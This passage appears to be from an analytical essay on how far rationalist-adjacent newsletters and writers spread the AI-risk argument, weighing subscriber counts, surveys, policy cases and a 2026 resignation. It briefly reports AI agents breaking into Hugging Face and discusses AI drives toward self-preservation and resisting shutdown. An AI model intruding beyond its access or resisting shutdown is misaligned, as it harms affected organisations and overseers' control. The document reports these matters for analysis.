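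Johnston found that much of the activity came from an overlapping group of accounts with ties to the AI industry, its political organisations and the White House. The group included the advocacy groups Leading the Future and Innovation Council Action, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which funds some of this political work. The White House shared a Pentagon account's call for "Americanism, not effective altruism". Johnston concluded that the accusation of running a concerted messaging campaign applies at least as well to the accusers as to the people they accuse.

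The posts are good evidence that people with money at stake helped spread the criticism, but weaker evidence that anyone directed it. Johnston searched for accounts that promoted these attacks, so his collection can't show what share of all critics have ties to industry. Thousands of people reacting to the same viral story would also produce a sudden peak without any planning. Wang treated shared employers and donations as signs of coordination, and Johnston's argument has much the same weakness when he infers a campaign from industry ties.

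However, he acknowledges that many safety groups are well funded and deserve scepticism. He also reports that critics with no known industry ties post heavily, and that a few of them are on the left and think the fears are hype.

Two of his earlier investigations come closer to showing coordination. In January he found suspicious similarities in posts by more than a dozen conservative influencers against a bill to keep advanced chips from China (Johnston, 2026, in *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill*). In April he looked into an interview request that a "Michael Chen" sent to Encode on behalf of a news site called The Wire by Acutus. In Model Republic's *The reporters at this news site are AI bots*, Johnston reported that he could find no such journalist, that AI generated the site's articles, and that the site had links to a firm central to OpenAI's political operation. Matching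 wording and an invented reporter are much harder to explain as coincidence than a shared former employer.

Johnston isn't neutral either. He runs The Midas Project, a nonprofit that calls itself a watchdog over AI companies, and he wants more regulation than the accounts he studied do. Readers who discount Mowshowitz because of his friends should also discount Johnston's interpretation, though they can check the posts for themselves.

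### When the money matters

Adelstein told Roytburg that the fact that some wealthy people agree AI is a serious risk "isn't an argument against it". Nor does an investor's belief that the risk is small count against that view. If an argument states its premises, a reader can test them without knowing who paid for it. Carlsmith wrote his estimate for Open Philanthropy, but sceptics can still assign their own probabilities to his six premises.

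A writer's ties matter more when readers have to take something on trust, such as an anonymous source, a forecast based on private conversations, or the writer's choice of which story to leave out. By that standard, the funding of Transformer's reporting deserves more scrutiny than the funding of an essay that sets out its whole case. Mowshowitz's unnamed clients matter most when he judges a company from experience that readers can't share.

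*The Power Grab of the AI Doomers* (Weiss-Blatt, 2026) contains both kinds of criticism. Weiss-Blatt names the rich backers of Yudkowsky's institute and calls people like him "extravagantly funded". Her other criticism does not depend on the institute's funding. The institute's June 2026 paper lists 28 ways governments could enforce a ban on research into superintelligence, including polygraphs, sting operations and software that monitors employees, and she argues that researchers would live under permanent suspicion.

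## Who reads these writers, and how it is known

Weiss-Blatt objects to the money behind AI risk writing because she thinks it buys influence, and the donors presumably give it for the same reason. Both assume that influential people read this writing, which is hard for outsiders to check. Newsletter writers don't have to publish their subscriber counts, and even they can learn little about a subscriber's job from an email address.

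Five kinds of evidence help. The table ranks them from weakest to strongest as proof that a newsletter made a difference to someone.

| Evidence | What it can establish | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Subscriber counts | How many addresses receive a newsletter | One person may hold several subscriptions and open none of the emails |
| Reader surveys | What the readers who answer do and think | The keenest readers are the likeliest to answer |
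| First-exposure surveys | Where members of a group first met an idea | People misremember, and those who met the idea and lost interest are missing |
| Personal testimony | That a particular person read something | A famous reader may be unlike all the others |
| Traceable action | That reading led someone to do something | Good cases are rare and usually have other causes too |

The ranking is almost reversed for measuring how many people read a newsletter, because a subscriber count can cover thousands of people and a vice president's remark covers only one. Showing that many policy staff read a newsletter therefore requires evidence from both ends of the table.

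### Subscriptions and recommendations

When Transformer, which covers the politics of AI, advertised for a head of audience in April 2026, it had over 11,000 subscribers and hoped for more than 20,000 by the end of the year. It reported "a particular expansion in DC" since its relaunch the previous September, but did not say how many subscribers it had there or how many of them worked in government. The new employee would also manage paid campaigns on LinkedIn. Some of the growth may therefore have come from advertising, which makes it weaker evidence that people in Washington were looking for the newsletter.

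Counts can also be too low. Someone can follow Mowshowitz for years on LessWrong or his WordPress site without joining his mailing list.

Recommendations make counts harder still to interpret. By the figures in *Substack and Other Blog Recommendations*, Mowshowitz's own recommendations had produced about 0.5 subscriptions elsewhere for each of his subscribers. Suppose every newsletter in a network passed readers on at that rate. A newcomer who subscribed to one newsletter would produce, on average, half a subscription to a second, a quarter of a subscription to a third, and so on:

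1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + … = 1 / (1 − 0.5) = 2

If someone signing up for one newsletter in an imaginary network accepts a suggestion to subscribe to another, the network gains two subscriptions but perhaps only one reader. Half of the subscriptions in this example come from recommendations, about the same share as Mowshowitz reported for his own newsletter. His newsletter apparently gains about as many subscriptions through recommendations as it gives to other newsletters.

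One newcomer would produce 1.25 subscriptions at a rate of 0.2 and five at a rate of 0.8. If ten newsletters have 10,000 subscribers each, their combined audience could range from 10,000 people who take all ten to 100,000 who take one each. Adding up the subscriber counts therefore gives only the largest possible number of email readers. Finding the true number would require comparing the mailing lists, which writers have good reasons to keep private.

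Recommendations bring in people from outside the rationalist community. Mowshowitz listed the ten newsletters that had sent him the most readers, leaving out those he recommended himself. Only three were mainly about AI. One of the others was about Indian culture and politics, and he was grateful for its recommendation because its author's interests seemed so far from his own. Another was about marketing and had published nothing since 2023. Readers who came from these newsletters may never have heard of LessWrong. They may also have accepted a whole screen of suggestions without looking at it, and no one can tell from a subscription alone whether they did.

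### Engineers and researchers

More is known about engineers and researchers than about other readers, because the rationalist community surveys itself. In *ACX Survey Results 2025* (2025), Alexander thanked the 5,975 people who took part and discussed the answers he found most interesting, on subjects from Long Covid to architecture. He did not discuss occupations, but they are included in the data, which anyone can download.

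Alexander's survey showed that comments can be a poor guide to what readers think. Whenever Astral Codex Ten covered crime, the comment section seemed full of people demanding the toughest possible punishment. But 86% of survey respondents wanted no jail time for a first-time shoplifter, and 66% wanted a month or less even for someone caught ten times. Alexander had misjudged his audience because the commenters were not typical of it.

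Survey respondents may not be typical readers, because who answers depends partly on who hears about the survey. LessWrong's community survey drew 3,083 responses in 2016, 61 in 2020, 186 in 2022 and 558 in 2023. The site's readership can hardly have changed that much. In 2023 the organiser had the survey advertised in one place after another to see how many new responses each produced.

With that caution, *2022 Survey Results* reports that of the 178 LessWrong respondents who named a profession, 105 (59%) worked with computers, including 64 in practical computing and 32 in AI. Another 15 were engineers, 11 worked in finance or economics, and four were lawyers. On a separate question about work status, six people (3.3%) chose government work. With so few answers, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.5% to 7%, even if the respondents had been a random sample.

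These figures are good evidence that people who build software read LessWrong, and some evidence that few officials do. They are weaker evidence about who reads the newsletters. The audiences overlap, but a forum where people argue about decision theory probably attracts more specialists than a newsletter people subscribe to for news about chatbots.

The organiser of the LessWrong census later compared Astral Codex Ten's survey respondents with the American public, in *the general social survey and the acx survey*. The respondents were younger, more often students and far more often men. They also appeared less worried about AI, which the organiser attributed to a difference in the questions. The national survey's question was about AI taking people's jobs, while Alexander's was about existential risk.

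First-exposure surveys are more useful for tracing influence because respondents report where their interest began. The effective altruism movement has regularly asked its members where they first heard of it. In 2024, 8.4% of respondents named Astral Codex Ten, up from 4.4% two years earlier. LessWrong's share fell from 39.1% in 2014 to below 10% by 2024. Personal contacts (17.9%) and the careers organisation 80,000 Hours (15.8%) had each introduced more people than Astral Codex Ten.

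However, about one respondent in seven had come to the survey through Astral Codex Ten. Without them, the newsletter's share fell from 8.4% to 4.6%. Excluding them probably overcorrects, because people who discovered the movement through Alexander are the most likely to follow his link to a survey. The true share is probably between the two figures.

Alexander's newsletter had also introduced 11.9% of the less engaged members to effective altruism, but only 5.4% of the highly engaged ones. Blog readers may be less inclined to join things, or a friend's invitation may work better than an essay. The question was about effective altruism, so these figures leave out anyone who learned about AI risk from Alexander but never took an interest in the movement.

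Machine learning researchers outside these circles are the most important test of the writers' reach, since they could act on the AI risk argument in their own work. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, mostly people who had published at a leading machine learning conference, and received 111 responses, two thirds of them from academics. Respondents rated their familiarity with several ideas on a five-point scale, from "never heard of it" to "know it well".

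One of those ideas was instrumental convergence, the step in the AI risk argument about resources and shutdown. In Field's detailed results, 21% of the experts knew the idea well or fairly well, while 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it. The remaining 16% or so must have known a little, so at least 37% had heard of it, and probably more, since the 63% includes some who had. The abstract's claim that only 21% "had heard of" it does not match these results.

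Even the corrected figures are low for an idea so central to the AI risk argument. Among academics, 70% had at most heard the term. About 9% of the overall sample were AI safety researchers, mostly from the fellowship programme that funded the survey. They would be expected to know the term, so familiarity among everyone else was lower than 21%.

Yet 51% of respondents agreed that drives for self-preservation and control would "spontaneously emerge" in sufficiently advanced AI. Many researchers evidently accepted something like the conclusion without knowing philosophers' and bloggers' name for it. Field did not ask where respondents had met these ideas, which could have come from Bostrom's book, a colleague or a film. The results therefore measure familiarity with the argument, not newsletter readership. They also predate *AI 2027* and the events of 2026.

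Field found that people who knew more about AI safety concepts worried more. Of those familiar with "scalable oversight", methods for supervising systems more capable than people, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off" a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the others. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research. But people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety, and a single survey cannot separate the two explanations.

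A small experiment within the survey comes closer to doing so. Field randomly gave each participant one of four short texts: a warning by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, an older one by the computer scientist Bill Joy, an excerpt from Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, or, for comparison, a magazine article that did not mention AGI. Participants rated the same nine statements before and after reading. Concern rose slightly, but not enough to rule out chance, and the Aschenbrenner excerpt had much the same effect as the magazine article.

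Only 87 people got past the reading, about 22 for each text, so the experiment could detect only a large effect. A few pages are also a poor test of a 165-page essay. The comments still suggest why some experts resisted. Two understood the forecast well enough to say which step they rejected. One complained of naive extrapolation from a graph, and the other compared its talk of orders of magnitude to the futurist Ray Kurzweil's predictions from Moore's law.

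### Investors

The evidence about investors is much thinner. The 11 people in finance or economics who answered LessWrong's 2022 survey could have been economists, accountants or fund managers.

Advertising gives indirect evidence of who follows these writers. In *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*, Abramovitch and Chen (2025) tried to measure the value for money of YouTube channels about AI risk, and readers argued in the comments about whose audience mattered most. Marcus Abramovitch pointed out that the trading firm Jane Street spends millions on advertising to potential traders, on channels such as Patel's podcast and the mathematics channel Stand-up Maths. Neither has an especially large audience, so the firm must value who is watching. Because the advertising is meant to attract recruits, it suggests an audience of gifted students and engineers more than one of people with money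 to invest. Abramovitch added that many billionaires watch Patel, but did not name any.

The investment fund that Aschenbrenner started after *Situational Awareness* is the clearest link between one of these essays and investors. Investors put money into the fund, which is better evidence than page views that some of them took his forecast of growth seriously.

Investing in Aschenbrenner's fund does not show that clients accepted his warnings. Someone could believe all the tenfold increases the essay forecasts, buy shares in chipmakers and ignore the part about controlling superintelligence. It is also unclear whether the essay persuaded the clients, since some may have known Aschenbrenner already or wanted to invest in AI anyway. If the fund's shares rise, that would show he was right about demand, but not whether AI is dangerous.

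### Policy staff and politicians

The best evidence that people in government read these writers is about individuals, the most senior of whom is Vice President JD Vance. In May 2025 the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat interviewed Kokotajlo on his podcast (Douthat, 2025, *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*). Vance was a guest soon afterwards, and *se gyges response to ai 2027*, a critique posted on LessWrong, quotes him as telling Douthat, "I actually read the paper of the guy that you had on." Vance named neither the paper nor its author, but from the context he almost certainly meant *AI 2027*.

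Vance had read *AI 2027* and said that AI worried him, but he disagreed with its central forecast, in which AI overtakes the best human researchers within two and a half years of the scenario's publication. In other parts of the interview, which Mowshowitz quoted in *AI #117* (2025), Vance expected "a relatively slow pace of change". He recalled that cash machines had not abolished bank tellers, and thought AI might let truck drivers sleep more and earn more. His greater concern was social, including what technology was doing to dating.

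Vance may also have taken a different lesson from *AI 2027*. The LessWrong critique argues that readers broadly understood it as a warning about competition with China, not about unsafe development. An official who read it that way might want American companies to speed up. Another LessWrong user thought this reading of Vance was uncharitable, and that getting a vice president even to discuss a pause was a remarkable success for any piece of writing. Both could be right, since nobody knows what Vance would have said if he hadn't read it.

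Mowshowitz reported in the same issue that Ivanka Trump, the president's daughter, had read *Situational Awareness*. Under the heading "Write That Essay", he took the two cases as encouragement to write essays. He also said that he writes some of his own posts for a small group of people, or even one person. The size of the mailing list hardly matters for such posts. The software engineer and writer Patrick McKenzie made the related point that senior politicians and their staff will get their information from somewhere, and the alternative could easily be a television pundit.

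Dean Ball's career is the best-documented case of a newsletter leading to a role in policy. He had worked at policy think tanks for ten years before he began writing about AI full time and launched Hyperdimensional in January 2024. His criticism of California's SB 1047 soon brought him wider attention. He described what happened next in The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean W. Ball on America's AI Action Plan*. A week or two after the November 2024 election, he published a post on what he thought the next administration should do about AI. The post did "reasonably well", and people he knew who were about to join the administration contacted him. He eventually spoke to Michael Kratsios, the incoming director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, who asked whether he would like to work in government.

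Ball spent four months there in 2025 and led the drafting of the AI Action Plan. In Statecraft's *How to Write the AI Action Plan*, he said he had "personally held the pen" for most of the process. This gave him power, because agencies' comments sometimes conflicted and the drafter decided between them.

The newsletter clearly helped, since Ball had not asked for a job and said the post prompted the first calls. But the callers already knew him, he had a decade of experience in policy, and he credited his introduction to Kratsios to "a lot of different social interactions". An unknown programmer with an equally good newsletter would probably not have received the same calls. Nathan Labenz, the podcast's host, presented Ball, who was new to AI but not to policy, as proof that a talented newcomer can reach the highest levels of influence in as little as a year.

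Ball's account also suggests that, if his experience was typical, a newsletter is most likely to influence officials before they take office. He advised anyone taking a policy job in government to have their ideas "pretty well baked" beforehand, because they would have no time to develop them once they arrived. At any moment he had 30 to 40 unread messages from people who wanted a meeting or an opinion.

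Dean Ball revived his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, after leaving the White House. In June 2026 he told Axios that he was joining OpenAI to lead a new team called Strategic Futures, which would work on the company's AI policy and internal governance (Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI*). The administration still paid attention to his opinions after it stopped approving of them. In July he posted on X about how the government might discourage the use of Chinese models. David Sacks asked whether he was promoting rules that would benefit his new employer, and Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon, called him AI's "supreme village idiot" (Axios' *Top Pentagon official blasts OpenAI's Dean Ball*).

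Ball's route to the White House is strong evidence that people close to power read at least one of these newsletters. But it does little to show that he brought the AI risk argument with him, because he doubts important parts of it and became known for opposing a safety bill.

### Putting a number on readers

If one reader can matter more than thousands, a simple count is a poor guide to a publication's importance. Abramovitch and Chen proposed a unit that takes this into account, the quality-adjusted viewer-minute. They modelled it on the measures that charity evaluators use to compare health programmes, so that donors could see what their money buys:

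adjusted minutes = views × video length × share watched × audience × fidelity × alignment

The first three terms give the total time people spent watching. The other three are judgements:

- *Audience* is the importance of the average viewer, where a person picked at random from the whole world counts as 1. Abramovitch and Chen expected values between 0.1 and 100, but suggested that an audience consisting only of the US president might be worth a billion.
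- *Fidelity* is how well a video conveys an important message, compared with an average video by Robert Miles, a well-known explainer of AI safety. It usually falls between 0.01 and 10.
- *Alignment* is how close the message is to the one the person doing the rating wants to spread, from 1 for a perfect match to −1 for its exact opposite.

Dividing the result by the cost gives adjusted minutes per dollar. Good AI safety channels achieved roughly 150 to 300. For comparison, paying people the average world income to watch videos would buy about 10 unadjusted minutes per dollar.

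The same formula works for a newsletter if reading time replaces viewing time. Imagine one with 10,000 subscribers, 40% of whom open an issue and read it for six minutes. That makes 24,000 minutes. Give it a fidelity of 0.5, the score Abramovitch and Chen gave The Cognitive Revolution, and an alignment of 1, and suppose the issue costs $3,000 to produce. Everything now depends on the value of the audience:

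| Assumed value of the average reader | Adjusted minutes | Adjusted minutes per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12,000 | 4 |
| 10 | 120,000 | 40 |
| 100 | 1,200,000 | 400 |

All three values are within the normal range, and the newsletter and its readers are the same in every row. The newsletter is less cost-effective than paying strangers to watch videos if the lowest value is used, and more cost-effective than the good YouTube channels if the highest is used.

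A single important reader has an even larger effect. If the president reads the issue for six minutes, at a value of a billion, those minutes are worth 3 billion adjusted minutes, 250,000 times as much as all the other readers together at a value of 1. By this measure, a writer would do better to spend years trying to reach one person than to build an audience, even if the chance of success were one in 100,000. This conclusion is only a guess because the value of a billion is a guess.

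Abramovitch and Chen's own audience scores rested on weak evidence. They gave Miles's viewers a 12 and those of Rational Animations, another channel, a 4, mainly because everyone Abramovitch asked about AI safety YouTubers thought of Miles first. He had asked roughly 50 people, most of whom he met at two social venues, and he acknowledged that the sample leaned towards San Francisco and AI safety. Michaël Trazzi, who makes videos about AI safety, objected that people thought of Miles because he had been the first person making such videos and for years almost the only one. The method also risks being circular, since it rates an audience highly for including people already in the field.

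Trazzi had a personal interest, because the pair had scored his work very low. They gave his YouTube channel an overall quality of 0.2 and his TikTok clips 0.1. He calculated 2.7 for YouTube and 1.0 for TikTok, having halved his first TikTok estimate after another commenter persuaded him to. Informed people using the same definitions thus differed tenfold or more about the same videos. Trazzi also showed that the estimate of how long people had watched his clips was about ten times too low. Better data could correct that ordinary mistake, but would not settle the disagreement about quality.

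Other commenters doubted that minutes were the right measure. The first minute someone hears about AI risk probably matters more than the hundredth. If so, counting minutes favours long podcasts over short introductions. One commenter ranked the channels by views per dollar instead, and Trazzi's TikTok clips came first by a wide margin. Abramovitch replied by asking when anyone had last acted on a video of a minute or less. Newsletters raise the same problem of how to value a long issue of Mowshowitz's roundup against a short article in Transformer.

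Abramovitch and Austin Chen could not agree on whether to include Patel's podcast. Chen wanted to include it because it reaches important people, and thought its audience was the best of all. Abramovitch left it out because few episodes are about AI safety. Both positions are reasonable, but the choice between them determines whether the podcast gets no score or is rated as having the most valuable audience of any.

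Another problem is that the alignment score depends on the rater's views. Someone who wants AI development to go faster could rate Mowshowitz's newsletter at −1 and conclude that every additional reader does harm. A donor may reasonably use such a score to decide what to fund, but other people can't use the result to judge how influential a newsletter is.

Some alternatives rely less on guesswork. The YouTuber Drew Spartz suggested using advertising prices, because advertisers spend money based on their opinion of an audience. He put the price at roughly $3 to $10 per thousand views for long videos, and estimated that views of short clips are worth 10 to 100 times less. But these prices reflect what viewers are likely to buy. Abramovitch said he would rather reach a poor computer science student at MIT than a moderately successful property developer in Miami, whereas most advertisers would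 choose the developer.

Another approach is to ask people what they think before and after they read something. The founder of the Existential Risk Observatory, which tries to inform the public about such risks, reported that an average of 22% of people changed their minds about whether AI was an existential risk after seeing its articles or videos, and that the change lasted. The organisation multiplied such rates by estimated audiences and claimed to have persuaded about 1.8 million people. The founder admitted that the audience estimates, mostly based on newspaper circulation, might be too high. The 22% is more useful, because it covers only people who had definitely seen the material. No comparable figure exists for Field's experts, whose views barely moved.

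When a writer asks readers to do something specific, counting how many do it is better still. The YouTube channel Siliconversations urged viewers to email their elected representatives about AI and gave them a tool for it. At most 80,000 views led to more than 2,000 emails, or at least one for every 40 views. Among the newsletter writers, Alexander has come closest to a similar count, though for voting rather than AI. Astral Codex Ten published voting guides for several cities, and he asked about them in his 2025 survey. Of the American voters who had a guide for their city, about half said it had changed their vote, 30% said it had not convinced them, and 20% had not known about it. Alexander put the total at about 500 changed votes.

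## Did they spread the ideas or keep them in one subculture?

Admirers credit the rationalist-adjacent writers with carrying the AI risk argument out of a small community, and critics say they kept it there. A newsletter with 11,000 subscribers can change what millions of people think about AI if the right subscribers repeat what they read, but it can also spend years telling its readers what they already believe. In *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, Landau-Taylor (2025) argues instead that the warnings spread all too well, because they inspired people to start the companies that now build AI.

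### The case for spread

The claim that these writers spread the argument rests on four premises:

1. The argument once circulated mainly among rationalists and a few academics.
2. These writers put it into forms that outsiders would read.
3. Influential outsiders took it up.
4. Those outsiders would not have met it as soon elsewhere.

The argument was always somewhat less confined than this suggests. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) became a New York Times bestseller and, according to Transformer, partly motivated the founding of OpenAI. But the discussion behind the book stayed obscure. In Asterisk's *Rat Traps* (2024), the writer Sheon Han, who discovered the rationalist blogs in 2015, recalls that well-read friends who spent a lot of time online seemed unaware of them. As late as August 2025, the blogger Zack M. Davis wrote to Cade Metz, a New York Times reporter working on a book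 about the community, and described his subject as an "internet ideology that no one has heard of" that drove the people behind DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. By 2022 some founders, donors and book buyers knew the argument's conclusion, but that year's census of adjacent blogs found few writers outside LessWrong who discussed it regularly.

The second premise holds for Karnofsky's series, Piper's explainer and *AI 2027*, but much less for Mowshowitz's weekly issues.

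Influential outsiders have read some of this work, including Vice President JD Vance and the officials who recruited Dean Ball, but neither Vance nor Ball accepts the whole argument. Most of the people known to have been persuaded are less famous, such as the alignment researcher who credited Karnofsky's series.

The fourth premise has the least support, because there were other causes at the time. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, anyone could see that AI was improving. In March 2023 thousands of people signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause, and Yudkowsky wrote in TIME magazine that he expected everyone on Earth to die if somebody built a too-powerful AI under present conditions. In May Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google to speak freely about the dangers. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic then signed a one-sentence statement that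 ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Newspapers around the world covered all of this, so Vance very probably already knew that experts feared extinction when he read *AI 2027* two years later.

Some converts say they came through one of these other routes. John Sherman, who had worked in television and video for decades, told Transformer that he knew nothing about AI until he came across Yudkowsky's TIME article. He now runs a nonprofit that teaches the general public about the risk of extinction.

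Several of the other possible causes also came from the rationalist community. Yudkowsky helped found it, and Bostrom developed his ideas in conversation with its members. So the evidence that the community spread the idea is much stronger than the evidence that its newsletters did.

The newsletters probably did more to help readers understand the reasons for thinking AI might end humanity than to spread the claim itself. Someone who learned of the claim from Cold Takes in 2021 would have read it in a newspaper by mid-2023, about two years later, and someone who started reading in 2025 learned of it no sooner. But newspapers published far less about why a system might resist shutdown or how AI could speed up its own research. Readers who can explain those steps may well have learned them sooner from an essay, a scenario or a long podcast.

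### How a small readership could matter

In the sociological model called the *two-step flow*, ideas pass from the media to "opinion leaders", who follow a subject closely, and from them to people who do not. Paul Lazarsfeld and his colleagues proposed it after following voters in Erie County, Ohio, through the 1940 presidential campaign. They had expected radio and newspapers to sway people directly, but voters mentioned conversations more often. Elihu Katz and Lazarsfeld developed the model in *Personal Influence* (1955), using interviews with about 800 women in Decatur, Illinois, about shopping, fashion, films and public affairs. They found opinion leaders at every level of society. Most leaders were influential on only one or two subjects, and they usually resembled the people they influenced.

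If the newsletters worked this way, their mailing lists could stay small while the idea kept spreading. Most people who picked it up would name as their source a podcast, or a friend or colleague who read far more about AI than they did. The idea would also spread most among people like the subscribers, because an engineer can be an opinion leader for other engineers but has much less influence on a teacher who has never met one.

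The effective altruism movement's own surveys fit this model, since more members first heard of the movement from someone they knew than from Astral Codex Ten. But the surveys didn't cover what those acquaintances had been reading. Testing the model would require surveying the acquaintances too.

If nobody remembers a newsletter, its admirers can always use the two-step flow as an excuse and say its ideas arrived through somebody else. To support this, they need evidence of the route, such as a link, a distinctive phrase or a copied mistake like the wrong page count in Chinese articles about *AI 2027*.

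### The case for confinement

Critics who think the ideas stayed in one subculture argue that the writers use insider jargon, that their newsletters draw readers from one another, and that the public is worried about other things.

Han complains in Asterisk that rationalist bloggers share enough jargon to fill a bingo card, including "updating" for changing one's mind and "inferential distance" for how much background a listener lacks. They also share a "shadow canon" of books, such as James C. Scott's *Seeing Like a State*, Robert Caro's *The Power Broker* and Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons*. They cite one another's blogs, Yudkowsky's Sequences and Alexander's archive. Han compares the result to a fandom, with Alexander as a father figure whose approval everyone wants. Han argues that people resist persuasion by those who don't speak their dialect, yet these bloggers write as if their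 audience were already friendly.

This describes much of LessWrong well, but it fits the AI newsletters less closely. Han's main examples are two posts by Yudkowsky, one of them about universal basic income, and Han doesn't count who cites whom. As a rough check, far more of the items in Mowshowitz's *AI #181* came from individuals' posts and company statements than from blogs, podcasts and older essays. Many of those individuals may belong to the same circle, so the count isn't conclusive, but it does show that Mowshowitz takes most of his material from outside the canon.

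Han also concedes that the blogs have had "outsized influence in Silicon Valley" and that much of their vocabulary has spread into the wider industry. But people can pick up a term without learning the argument behind it, and few of the researchers in Field's survey knew "instrumental convergence" well.

Davis thinks the community's way of talking was an advantage with engineers. Ray Kurzweil had also predicted superintelligence and was better known than Yudkowsky, but it was Yudkowsky who came to influence the founders of AI labs. He thinks this is because people easily mistook Kurzweil's visions for a religion, whereas Yudkowsky's essays on probability and evidence sounded credible to people fluent in science and technology. A comparison of two men is too little to prove this. But if Davis is right, the style that puts off general readers helped get people who could build AI to listen to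 the argument.

The newsletters do share some readers, since many of Mowshowitz's subscribers came through recommendations from other newsletters. But some of the newsletters that sent him the most readers cover subjects far from AI, so his ideas probably also reached people who aren't rationalists.

Critics who say the ideas stayed in one subculture have their best evidence on the general public. Transformer argued in April 2026 that the AI safety field excluded ordinary people by design. It said the field's members assumed that a small group of clever people could solve the problem by talking to researchers, executives and officials, and feared that publicity would start a race. In a 2024 survey, 17 prominent people in AI safety named overly theoretical argument and insularity among the field's main mistakes. A march to Anthropic's office in San Francisco in March 2026 drew between a few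 dozen and a couple of hundred people, mostly men and nearly all white. Some of their signs made jokes that only people who follow AI news would understand. In a 2025 Seismic poll, extinction ranked last among concerns about AI in every demographic group. Women were more than twice as concerned about AI as men, yet few work in the field.

As a remedy, Transformer proposes starting with what people already dislike, such as lost jobs, surveillance, data centres and what chatbots do to children. Alex McCoy, an organiser at the advocacy group Humans First, says these problems share one cause, a small set of investors and executives who answer to nobody. A movement built on these grievances could then introduce extinction as the most extreme form of the same worry.

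Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, objects that such a movement would drop the issue of extinction as soon as it got in the way. Popular causes don't always make good policy, and he thinks a clumsy campaign could destroy the field's main assets, which are its experts' credibility and the public's vague support for regulation. His worry is reasonable, since a county's ban on new data centres wouldn't change an AI system's goals. But extinction is already at the bottom of the public's list of concerns, so it has little popularity to lose.

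Michael Vassar, a former head of Yudkowsky's institute, suggested to Metz in October 2025 that the writers had chosen the harder audience. In the conversation, which Davis published, Vassar said he and Yudkowsky had found taxi drivers and shop workers more reasonable about the argument than educated people. He said taxi drivers felt strongly that humanity shouldn't make itself extinct, while members of the elite tended to ask whether extinction was just the nature of things. According to Vassar, this was why Yudkowsky and Soares wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for the general public. He was relying on conversations, not a survey, and the drivers and shop workers may have agreed only to be polite.

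A defender of the newsletters could accept nearly all of this but reply that the subculture includes the people who build AI. Persuading a few hundred researchers at frontier labs may do more than mildly worrying ten million voters, because researchers can change a test, refuse a project or leave. July's open letter calling for a slowdown, for instance, came from lab employees. Engineers and researchers are also these writers' best-documented readers.

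This reply defends the choice of audience but leaves two problems. Most of these writers want laws or treaties of some kind, and researchers can slow down a company but cannot pass a law. The audience may also be too close to the subject to judge it well. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, observes in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* (2026) that people at the labs, especially Anthropic, "operate with a religious energy" and are often out of touch. He blames their surroundings, not the individuals. Lambert himself thinks the chance of complete extinction is too low to be worth discussing.

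### The resignation of Jacob Coxon

On the evening of 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced in seven posts on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of text. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that the people building AI sincerely believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that he had given up his equity to leave.

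Coxon's account had fewer than a hundred followers. About 100 million people saw his posts within two days, according to *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press report in Fortune. By 13 September the thread had 169 million views. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) put that at 28 times the figure for Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in 2024, which implies about six million for Leike's. By 25 September the total was 173 million, so nearly all the views came in the first five days. Views are a loose measure, but Coxon's thread on extinction had more than twice as many as were reported for Shumer's February essay on jobs.

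Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) covered the reply the next morning. Hubinger put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade above 10%. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed.

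Johnston cites polling by Blue Rose Research that suggests public attention to AI rose more in one week than in the previous year. People can pay attention to a warning without believing it, and the finding doesn't show whether extinction moved up from the bottom of the public's list of concerns. But the message had clearly spread beyond the subculture. Whether the newsletters helped spread it is a separate question.

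#### What Coxon had read

ChinaTechNews' *Who is Jacob Coxon, the ex-Anthropic researcher warning AI could kill us* (2026) retells much of a Wall Street Journal profile. Coxon read Bostrom's *Superintelligence* at school. In 2020, as he finished a mathematics degree at Cambridge, OpenAI released GPT-3, which he called the "wow" moment. He then joined London's rationalist community and lived at Newspeak House, a shared house and event space where several future AI insiders also spent time. He has since said he identifies with rationalist thinking but not with some of the habits that go with it, such as polyamory and veganism.

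He joined OpenAI in 2023 and was not alarmed at first when members of its safety team left, because he assumed that governments would agree to slow AI down if they had to. In May 2026 he moved to Anthropic, partly because he thought it was more open about the risks. Then OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and METR's report in late August showed that the break-in was worse than he had understood. Before he resigned, he went for a walk in Berkeley with Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI colleague who had led the writing of *AI 2027*, and Kokotajlo urged him to quit.

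A book, a model, a group of friends, a security breach and a colleague all appear in this history, but no newsletter does. That is only weak evidence against the newsletters' influence, since a newspaper profile has no reason to list someone's subscriptions, and a member of London's rationalist community would very probably have read Alexander. The clearest tie to these writers is *AI 2027*, which Alexander rewrote. Goertzel notes that Coxon told TIME he was inspired by Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project and hoped to do work "in that vein". We can't tell from this how much the scenario influenced him and how much Kokotajlo himself did. Katz and Lazarsfeld would have expected the person to have more influence than the text, especially a person who had held a similar job and resigned from it.

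Goertzel thinks Coxon entered the labs as a committed "doomer" who planned to change them from inside. Coxon did know the argument years before he trained a model, but the rest of Goertzel's account fits poorly with what Coxon did. He spent three years making models more capable, left the politics to governments, and considered moving into safety work only near the end. Will DePue, a former colleague, described him to the Journal as a "normal researcher".

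#### Why it spread

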